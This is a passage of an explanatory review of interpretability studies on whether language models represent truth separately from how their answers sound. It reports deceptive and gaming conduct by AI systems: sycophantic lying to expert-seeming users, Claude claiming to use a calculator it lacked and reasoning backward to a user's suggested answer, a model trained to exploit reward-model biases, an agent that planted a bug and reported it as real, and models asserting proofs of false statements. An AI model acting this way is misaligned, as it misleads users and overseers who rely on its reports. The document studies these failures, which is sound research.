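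The toy model is more informative. Its training sequences have four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise the researchers draw both at random. A network that has memorised the facts can improve its prediction of the last token by working out which kind of sequence it is in. If there are very many attributes, the average saving is

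*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is a full bit when half the sequences are true, and still 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest network they analysed has a single layer, and its method is easy to follow. For each subject it has stored the matching attribute, and for each attribute the matching subject. By the second subject, it has added up what it expected from the first pair and subtracted what it saw. After "France, Paris" it has

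(Paris − Paris) + (France − France)

and everything cancels. After "France, Rome" it has

(Paris − Rome) + (Italy − France)

and nothing does. If every term has weight 1, the squared length of this sum is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one. The network then rescales its whole activation to a fixed length. A false pair takes up much of that length, which leaves less for the next prediction, so the network spreads its probability widely. After a true pair it bets heavily on the right attribute. The same rescaling puts true and false sequences on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which is what a linear probe detects.

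When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of such a network on 99% true sequences, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. In their tests of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the right answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations tended to raise its probability again.

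They don't claim that large models use this mechanism, and they expect there are others. The toy model does show that a truth direction can form when no tone or vocabulary distinguishes false statements from true ones. Real text has such clues. An encyclopaedia's style, for example, usually accompanies true statements, so a network trained on real text could easily end up with a direction that mixes truth and style. In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject, so a popular mistake would count as true.

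### Falsehoods that truth probes miss

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how widely one truth direction applies. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.3. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

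Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four, even when the "truth" was a fact about hobbits, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. To produce those lies, the team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of the user ("I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley") and the answer the user favoured. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's.

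A model that defers to a user whose biography presents them as an expert may not always be lying. A student who defers to a mathematics professor can sincerely change her mind, and if the model's estimate of the right answer actually changed in the same way, a truth probe that detects no falsehood is working correctly.

Probes also failed on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe trained on that dataset scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, which is equivalent to 0.72 with the labels swapped. The probe therefore probably detected something close to literal truth and seemed to fail only because of the labelling.

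A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. To separate them, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe worked on the kind of statement it was trained on but was close to chance on the others.

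The angle between two probes might seem to show directly whether they measure the same thing. Researchers usually report its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In this study the ordinary cosine predicted transfer between datasets only moderately (*R*² = 0.56), because activations hardly vary along most of their dimensions. A version that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary predicted it almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98). With Σ as the covariance of the test data, it is

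cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the variance-weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and probes along the two directions will mostly agree.

Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy for both pretrained Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 for the chat versions. Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, seems to have moved agreement with the user further from other falsehoods in activation space. This would be expected if rewards for approval teach a model to treat agreeing as distinct from stating facts, though the comparison can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

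### Sycophancy in two models

Models may differ in how they organise these directions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a user who is factually wrong with giving in to a user's opinion on a question that has no correct answer. In both cases, the user pushed back after the assistant had corrected them or taken a neutral position. The researchers trained a probe on each kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other. They also built a steering direction from each and used it to raise and lower the rate of both.

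| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe tested on factual sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe tested on opinion sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on opinion sycophancy | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe tested on factual sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The first four rows are AUROCs. In Gemma, either direction changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, each direction mainly affected its own kind. For example, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19.

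So in Gemma, but not in Llama, giving way looks like a single social habit that operates whether or not a fact is at stake. Both models are small, and the two sets of conversations may differ in uncontrolled ways. But if two ordinary chat models can differ this much on two varieties of one behaviour, a result about truth and presentation in one model may well not hold in another.

### Lying to order and playing a part

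Instructions can change a model's answers without changing the facts, so they are useful for testing what a truth probe detects. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements true or false, sometimes telling them to answer dishonestly. Under dishonest instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%. Mistral-7B mostly did not comply, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. The team probed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and could read the answer from the middle layers of both models under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions.

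Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the fact and reverses it late, when choosing a token. Their probes don't support this, because the probes predict the model's answer rather than whether the statement is true. If one boundary correctly predicts the answer under both honest and dishonest instructions, it must score the same true statement in opposite ways depending on the instruction, so it is tracking the model's upcoming answer. A late reversal is also hard to reconcile with their other analysis, which broke the activations down into thousands of finer features. In Llama, the features under honest and dishonest instructions diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of 32.

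Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, avoided this problem by fitting their probes to ordinary true and false statements, then applying them to models playing historical figures. They compared false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an ether carries light waves, with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The probe scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

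| Training | Rise in the probe's score for the false beliefs | Model defends them when challenged | Model reasons from them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on a written description of the character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. That row concerns other falsehoods, and the rise of 0.28 is for statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities.

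After training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the historical figure 98% of the time, while the probe's scores for the figure's beliefs barely changed. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's voice and claims can change without much change in how it represents facts. The separation does not always hold, since heavier training shifted the probe's scores too. The second row suggests that these scores are a poor measure of conviction, because character training made the model defend its false beliefs about as stubbornly as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the shift in scores.

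### A right value that never reaches the output

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found that a model's output can differ from what it represents even when the task gives it no reason to lie, please a judge or play a role. Their prompt assigned a word to one label, such as KEY1 = [apple], and after some filler text assigned another word to a second label. After more filler, the model had to give the first label's word. Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong word from the list of possible values. On those trials, with 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

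They express this as the ratio of the information that reaches the answer to the information in the activations. With 50 equally likely words, naming the right one takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. A reading of the activations that is right 74% of the time carries at least 3.3 of those bits, by the inequality they use, and the model's answer on these trials used almost none of that information. Repeating the assignment at intervals up to the question nearly eliminated the errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400.

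The probe's success should be discounted somewhat, because the prompt contains both words and the activations may hold both without marking which one belongs to KEY1. A probe trained on the right answers can learn to pick out whichever word came first, and would then be doing the step that the model failed to do. Even so, the right word was still present when the model chose another. The wrong answer would probably have looked fine to a reader who didn't check the prompt, although the task didn't reward the model for convincing anyone.

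### Directions for how an answer sounds

Confidence is the aspect of presentation that researchers can most easily compare with knowledge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction inside a model governs how much doubt it expresses. This expressed uncertainty correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the content of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. A model's tone is therefore a poor guide to how settled its answer is. The gap between expressed and semantic uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty did alone.

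Ji and colleagues steered the model along this direction and reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30% on average. The reduction doesn't require new knowledge, because a wrong answer stops counting as a confident hallucination once the model hedges it. The result is good evidence that expressed confidence can change separately from the knowledge it is supposed to reflect.

Presentation and error are less cleanly separated inside the networks that judge answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied eight reward models using 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one faulty. For the professional topics, lawyers prepared good answers and a language model rewrote each to include one fault, such as invented authority, a missing reasoning step or missing caveats, while keeping its length and structure. The reward models did especially badly when caveats were removed,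 and one scored the careful answer higher in only 21% of those pairs.

A reward model of this type computes its score as *w*·*h*, where *h* is its final activation and *w* is a fixed set of weights. For each kind of fault that fooled a model, the team averaged the change in *h* from the good answer to the faulty one and called the result a hacking direction. They also computed a style direction by taking the average activation for the longest quarter of a set of good answers and subtracting the average for the shortest quarter. They then measured the cosine between the two directions.

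| Reward model | Cosine between hacking and style directions |
|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 0.65 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1), 8B | 0.52 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3), 0.6B | 0.51 |
| GRM (Llama 3.2), 3B | 0.46 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2), 3B | 0.44 |
| FsfairX (Llama 3), 8B | 0.27 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 0.20 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 0.17 |

The average cosine is 0.40. The square of a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so at this average about a sixth of what distinguishes a successful error also distinguishes a long answer from a short one. That share is over 40% in the model at the top of the table and 3% in the one at the bottom. The lowest figures may be due to chance, because Ying and colleagues found that activations in their data effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions, and two random directions in a 100-dimensional space typically have a cosine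 of about 0.1 in size.

The contrast between long and short answers is only loosely one of "style", because long answers also tend to contain more information. Liu and colleagues reply that it captures more than length, since positions along it correlate only weakly with differences in length between the paired answers (0.20 on average). It could still reflect differences in content as well as in elaboration, vocabulary and confidence.

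To find out which part causes the errors, they removed directions from *w* and counted how often each reward model then preferred the good answer. On the faults that had misled the models most, the rate was initially 62%. Removing the style direction lowered it by an average of 0.8 percentage points, removing the part of the hacking directions unrelated to style raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole hacking directions raised it by 16.7. The team concludes that style and fault interact in the network. But there could be a simpler explanation, because the rate changes only when the order of two answers reverses. Suppose a faulty answer scores 1 point higher than the good one, and style and the fault each add 0.6 points to its score. The order would then reverse only if both effects were removed, even without any interaction between them.

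In the smaller InternLM2 model, where the overlap was greatest, removing the style direction made the verdicts on those faults 15 points worse, a result hidden by the average. That model evidently used style, or the content that comes with it, to recognise good answers, even though style also misled it.

### Readable is not used

A probe may read information that the network doesn't use, and a probe's failure, like the one in Wen's experiment, doesn't show that the information is absent. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models a question followed by either the right answer or a wrong one. Probes on the middle layers could tell the two cases apart, with up to 85% accuracy in the largest model. He then replaced the activations from the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, with those from the right-answer run. In the two models where this procedure worked properly,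 no group of layers consistently restored the model's preference for the right answer. The distinction may build up across many layers, so that no single replacement is enough, or the model's preference may not depend on the signal that the probes read.

Ying and colleagues found the same gap between reading and steering. On factual questions, their specific truth directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, and most of them had a positive effect. The general direction, which was accurate on every kind of statement, lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that a general probe may be adding up several specific directions that the network uses individually but not as a sum.

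Finding separate directions for truth and presentation doesn't show that a model has separate capabilities for them. In the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, one set of weights stores the facts, detects the false pair and sets the confidence of the next prediction. A researcher could still find the truth direction and steer along it, but damaging those weights would impair both knowledge and confidence. A direction represents the result of a computation, and one computation can produce several results. Showing that separate components produce them requires following the computation, as circuit tracing attempts to do.

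### A two-way steering test

Steering can still test whether truth and presentation have separable effects on a working model. Baez's team applied the logic of double dissociation to two kinds of sycophancy, and the same design would suit truth and presentation. A researcher would need questions with known answers, a truth direction from labelled statements, and a presentation direction from pairs of answers with the same content that judges accept at different rates. She would then steer the model forwards and backwards along each direction in turn, and measure how often it is right and how often people accept its answers.

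Because overall approval counts right and wrong answers together, she would have to measure acceptance separately for each. If accuracy is *a*, and judges accept a share *t* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones, approval is *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*. These invented figures show what clean separation would look like:

| | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
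| No steering | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Steering for truth | 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Steering for presentation | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Steering for truth raises approval by 4 points here, although the answers are no more persuasive. The columns for accuracy and for wrong answers accepted separate the two effects. If steering for presentation also changed accuracy, or steering for truth also increased acceptance of wrong answers, the directions would not be separable in this sense. The test also needs a random direction of the same length as a control, because steering strongly in any direction can garble a model's text and lower the values in every column.

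Each published experiment covers part of this design. Marks and Tegmark steered for truth and measured which statements the model labelled true, and Ying's team measured the probabilities of right and wrong answers, but neither asked judges whether the output convinced them. Ji and colleagues steered an aspect of presentation and counted confident errors. The HARVE experiments changed the judge rather than the model that writes the answers. Two studies come closest in form. Baez and colleagues steered along two directions and measured both behaviours each time. In an earlier study they describe, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently. Praise is a matter of presentation and agreement often conflicts with the truth, but neither study measured accuracy or readers' approval.

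The presentation half of the test looks feasible now, because Ji's method already makes short answers more or less assertive, and people could judge those answers. The truth half is harder because in Ying's experiment the useful directions mostly strengthened right answers that the model already favoured and had almost no effect where it favoured a wrong one. With an effect this weak, accuracy might not change even if the truth direction were entirely separate from presentation.

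## Whether models compute answers and explanations by separate mechanisms

People who doubt an answer often ask how the speaker reached it, and a clear explanation makes the answer more convincing. Language models nearly always give one when asked. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces a particular output, which let them compare a calculation with the model's own description of it.

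### Tracing an output back to the prompt

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a replacement network that imitates a large part of the original model using a much larger set of units, called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

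An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

*A* = *a*ₛ · *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The input to a feature is the sum of these influences. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from "Texas", with activity 4 and weight 0.5, and from "say a capital", with activity 3 and weight 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, so the graph predicts that switching off "Texas" will remove 2 of the 3.2 units. Real graphs are far too large to read, so a program typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand.

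Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement network, the team checked it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude's answer changed to Sacramento.

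The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the cases they published were ones where it had worked. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they can't explain why a model uses one part of the prompt and not another. Each case is therefore evidence that a mechanism exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

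Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

When the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer in this longer exchange contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

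The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to add.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions. This is plausible, but the graph traces only how Claude computed the answer 95, and not how it produced the sentence about carrying. The evidence for a separate explanation mechanism is that this sentence doesn't match the computation in the graph.

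The explanation describes a correct way to add these numbers, carrying the 1, and a reader can confirm the sum by following the steps. It is false only in claiming that Claude used this method. In this case, the ability to add is separate from knowledge of how people describe adding, though an expert would need both.

### A cosine that Claude can't calculate

A model can also give an equally good explanation for an answer it did not calculate. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems in which Claude wrote out its reasoning. One required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Claude finding the square root of 64, as its written steps implied, so the researchers call this reasoning faithful.

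The other two problems required cos(23423), which Claude 3.5 Haiku can't work out directly. In one, Claude gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for truth. They concede that Claude may have done something that doesn't appear in the graph, such as favouring values near 1 and −1, where cosines most often fall.

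In the remaining problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. The graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine, so that multiplying by 5 would give the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is plausible but wrong.

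To check this account, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and Claude's output moved away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested. Claude's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, but on the square root problem Claude sometimes wavered and still always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer.

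Changing the suggestion is arguably the stronger test, because it needs no replacement network and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. Claude's written steps followed the arithmetic when it could do it, and otherwise followed the user's belief. Similarly, when Wen's reading model lacked the passage it needed, it could improve only its arguments. But Claude still had to divide 4 by 5 correctly to write a false step that would satisfy the user.

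The prompts were few and artificial, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. The graphs also don't show why Claude used the hint at all, because that depends on attention.

### Deciding whether to answer

The same paper describes a mechanism more directly relevant to confident errors. In conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. It answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about, its response is an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model answered with a seemingly random sport.

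This mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Claude recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

Claude's willingness to answer thus depended on whether the name was familiar, while a correct answer required a specific fact about the person. The two usually go together because text that mentions a person often also contains facts about them. When Claude recognizes a name but lacks the fact, a reader can't tell from the tone of its answer. The Batkin intervention comes close to separating confidence from correctness, since it made Claude assert something without giving it any new information. However, the interventions had to be much stronger than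 normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computations of a model that another team had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for following a poem with an extra verse about it. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, regardless of subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they were presented outside a conversation. Suppressing such features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence bypassed the bias features, so training had also linked chocolate to recipes directly.

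This model's information about its judge therefore shaped its answers separately from its information about poems or soup. The training documents described the biases explicitly, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces the same mechanism.

### Removing the units that respond to language

Attribution graphs follow one prompt at a time, but ablation can test whether a whole ability depends on particular units. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by selecting the places that respond more to sentences than to material such as lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method, called a localizer, to the units of language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that ablating the units this localizer selected significantly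 impaired the models on linguistic tasks, and extends the approach to mathematics and to reasoning about other people's thoughts.

The result shows that the selected units matter for language, but a double dissociation also requires damage that impairs knowledge or reasoning and spares language. A double dissociation is harder to demonstrate in a language model than in a person. Someone with global aphasia can show what they know by moving chess pieces, but a language model has to read and answer reasoning problems in text, so damage to its language units may lower its reasoning score even if those units play no part in reasoning. Researchers also have to remove an equal number of randomly chosen units for comparison, since any large enough loss will harm a network.

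Even a clean result would separate formal from functional competence, not convincing answers from correct ones.

### What a model can put into words

If a model's explanations and answers use different information, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports experiments of this kind at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once, including for speech.

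They looked for the parts of a model's activations that it could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in its activations, *h*_ℓ, would affect the final activations at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Combining *J*_ℓ with the last layer gives a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. Averaging over many texts identifies what the model is generally able to produce, rather than what it is about to produce in one context. The researchers call activations built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the "J-space". It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

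The J-space includes steps that a model uses without writing them down. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, and replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The model would be accurate if it described those steps, so not all arithmetic shows the mismatch found in the addition of 36 and 59.

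Other tasks don't depend on the J-space, even when it contains the relevant information. Gurnee's team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, but the swap almost always changed the model's reports and had little effect on its continuations.

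They found the same split in a task involving line lengths. Changing the count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties made the model report that a 46-character line had 65 characters, but it still broke lines in the same places when it continued the text.

These experiments are stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the addition case, because the intervention changed what the model reported without affecting its performance. They also suggest a possible reason Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition wrongly, though this is a guess. Its rough-size and last-digit features may lie outside the J-space, which would leave it no direct way to report them. In the later models, swapping the directions for number words often did not change the answer, either because the models handle small numbers outside the J-space or because these directions capture them poorly.

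### Fluent text with less reasoning behind it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at each token across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still did well at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding answers in a text. Under the strongest ablation, it scored below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems that combine two facts, trivia questions without answer options, translation and summarization.

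The ablated model still wrote fluent, plausible text. When it made errors, it had often replaced a specific inference, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, with something more generic. This is direct evidence that a model can still write plausible text when the reasoning that makes the text correct is damaged. The result also resembles the missing half of the dissociation between language and reasoning, although it comes from a different method and different models.

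The separation is only partial, because the ablated model also wrote worse sonnets, which depend heavily on form. The researchers didn't test whether readers found the model's wrong answers as convincing as before.

The model lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space. An explanation written before the answer can therefore help the model reach it, whereas Claude's account of carrying the 1 could not have done so because it came after the answer.

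A training experiment suggests that explanations and actions can also share representations. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then gave it 27 records of work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, created one by editing the code, and now had to report its progress. This time they did not ask the model to reflect. A language model graded the reports from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real.

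| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activations | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Without 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Training the model on the reflections it would give if asked also made its reports more honest when it wasn't asked to reflect. Removing the related directions undid most of the gain in honesty. If explanation and behaviour always ran on separate mechanisms, this training should have changed only the reflections.

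### People also misdescribe how they calculate

One objection is that people can't observe their own mental processes any better than models can. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that readers can't observe the process by which their brains turn lines and curves into words. Similarly, if someone sees at a glance that 36 and 59 make 95 and is asked how she did it, she might well recite the method she learned at school. Her account would be wrong, but that wouldn't mean she can't add.

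This objection defeats any argument from the addition case that convincing answers in general are made without knowledge. Claude got the right answer by a method that works, and the other method it described also works. Its mistake was about which method it had used, which is a matter of self-knowledge rather than arithmetic. The experiments with the Spanish passage support the comparison with people, since the model could write correct Spanish while its report of the language was wrong.

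The objection doesn't work for the cosine example. People bluff too, but a teacher can usually treat a pupil's written working as evidence of ability, because a pupil who can't do a sum will struggle to write convincing working for it. A model trained on huge numbers of worked solutions can write the working for a calculation it can't do, so its explanation is useful only as far as the reader can check the steps. The reader can easily check 36 + 59, but checking the cosine takes a calculator, which would give the answer without the model.

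## Whether the gap between convincing and correct narrows as models improve

People who can't check an explanation can still rely on it if the model that wrote it is rarely wrong. As models improve, the gap between convincing and correct output could therefore narrow in two ways. Fewer of the answers that people accept might be wrong, or people might accept fewer of the wrong answers. With *a* again for a model's accuracy, and *t* and *f* for the shares of right and wrong answers that judges accept, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

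(1 − *a*)*f* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Some invented figures show how far this share can diverge from the false positive rate, *f*:

| Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| 95% | 80% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% | 5% |

In the last row, wrong answers are as convincing as right ones, so the judges' approval doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. Of the answers they accept, 5% are wrong, the same share as among all answers. Users are still much better off than in the first row, because the model makes far fewer mistakes. Most of the evidence on real models is about accuracy, and there is much less on *f*.

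### Olympiad proofs in 2025

Mathematics has the clearest record, because experts usually agree on whether a proof is correct. *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a school competition that requires full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts marked each attempt out of 7. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 25%, and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that require only a numerical answer.

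The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous proof. The models' confidence was therefore almost no help in judging whether they had succeeded, unlike that of human contestants, who usually know when they have failed.

Clarity was not a good guide to correctness either. The judges found the proofs of o3-mini and o1-pro clear and logical, but these models averaged only 0.9 and 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points but presented its work badly, sometimes putting an entire proof in the box meant for a final answer. Some errors were also hard to spot. o3-mini often labelled a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it, and all four of Gemini's attempts at the last problem cited works that the team could not find.

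Petrov's team then had three language models mark the same proofs, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. Averaging the published totals gives these marks out of 42:

| Grader | Four best models | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini hardly distinguished the better proofs from the nearly worthless ones. It gave its highest marks to QwQ, probably because that model's simple attempts were easy to follow, and its lowest to two models whose solutions were often disorganised. Presentation seems to have affected its marks more than correctness did.

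### Better proofs and better graders in 2026

A year later, the best models scored far higher on the same competition. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. It puts the best score a year earlier at just below 5%, but this omits Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%. On the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, a DeepSeek model scored 86%, enough to place it among the top three human participants.

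*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. All six proofs the system submitted had passed its internal verification panel, but only four received full marks. The other two together earned 2 of the 14 points available for them.

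Other graders had improved a lot since 2025. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks were within one percentage point of the final marks for each of the three models that *Beyond Benchmarks* compares. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher marks, including 66% for Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, which received a final mark of 47%. These comparisons probably overstate the graders' accuracy, because the people who set the final marks were reviewing marks that a jury of models had already given.

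MathArena also tests whether models will claim to prove something false. Its researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or said it couldn't prove it.

| Model | Final-answer problems | 2026 USAMO proofs | False statements handled correctly |
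|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 95% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 74% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76% | 61% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 47% | 5% |

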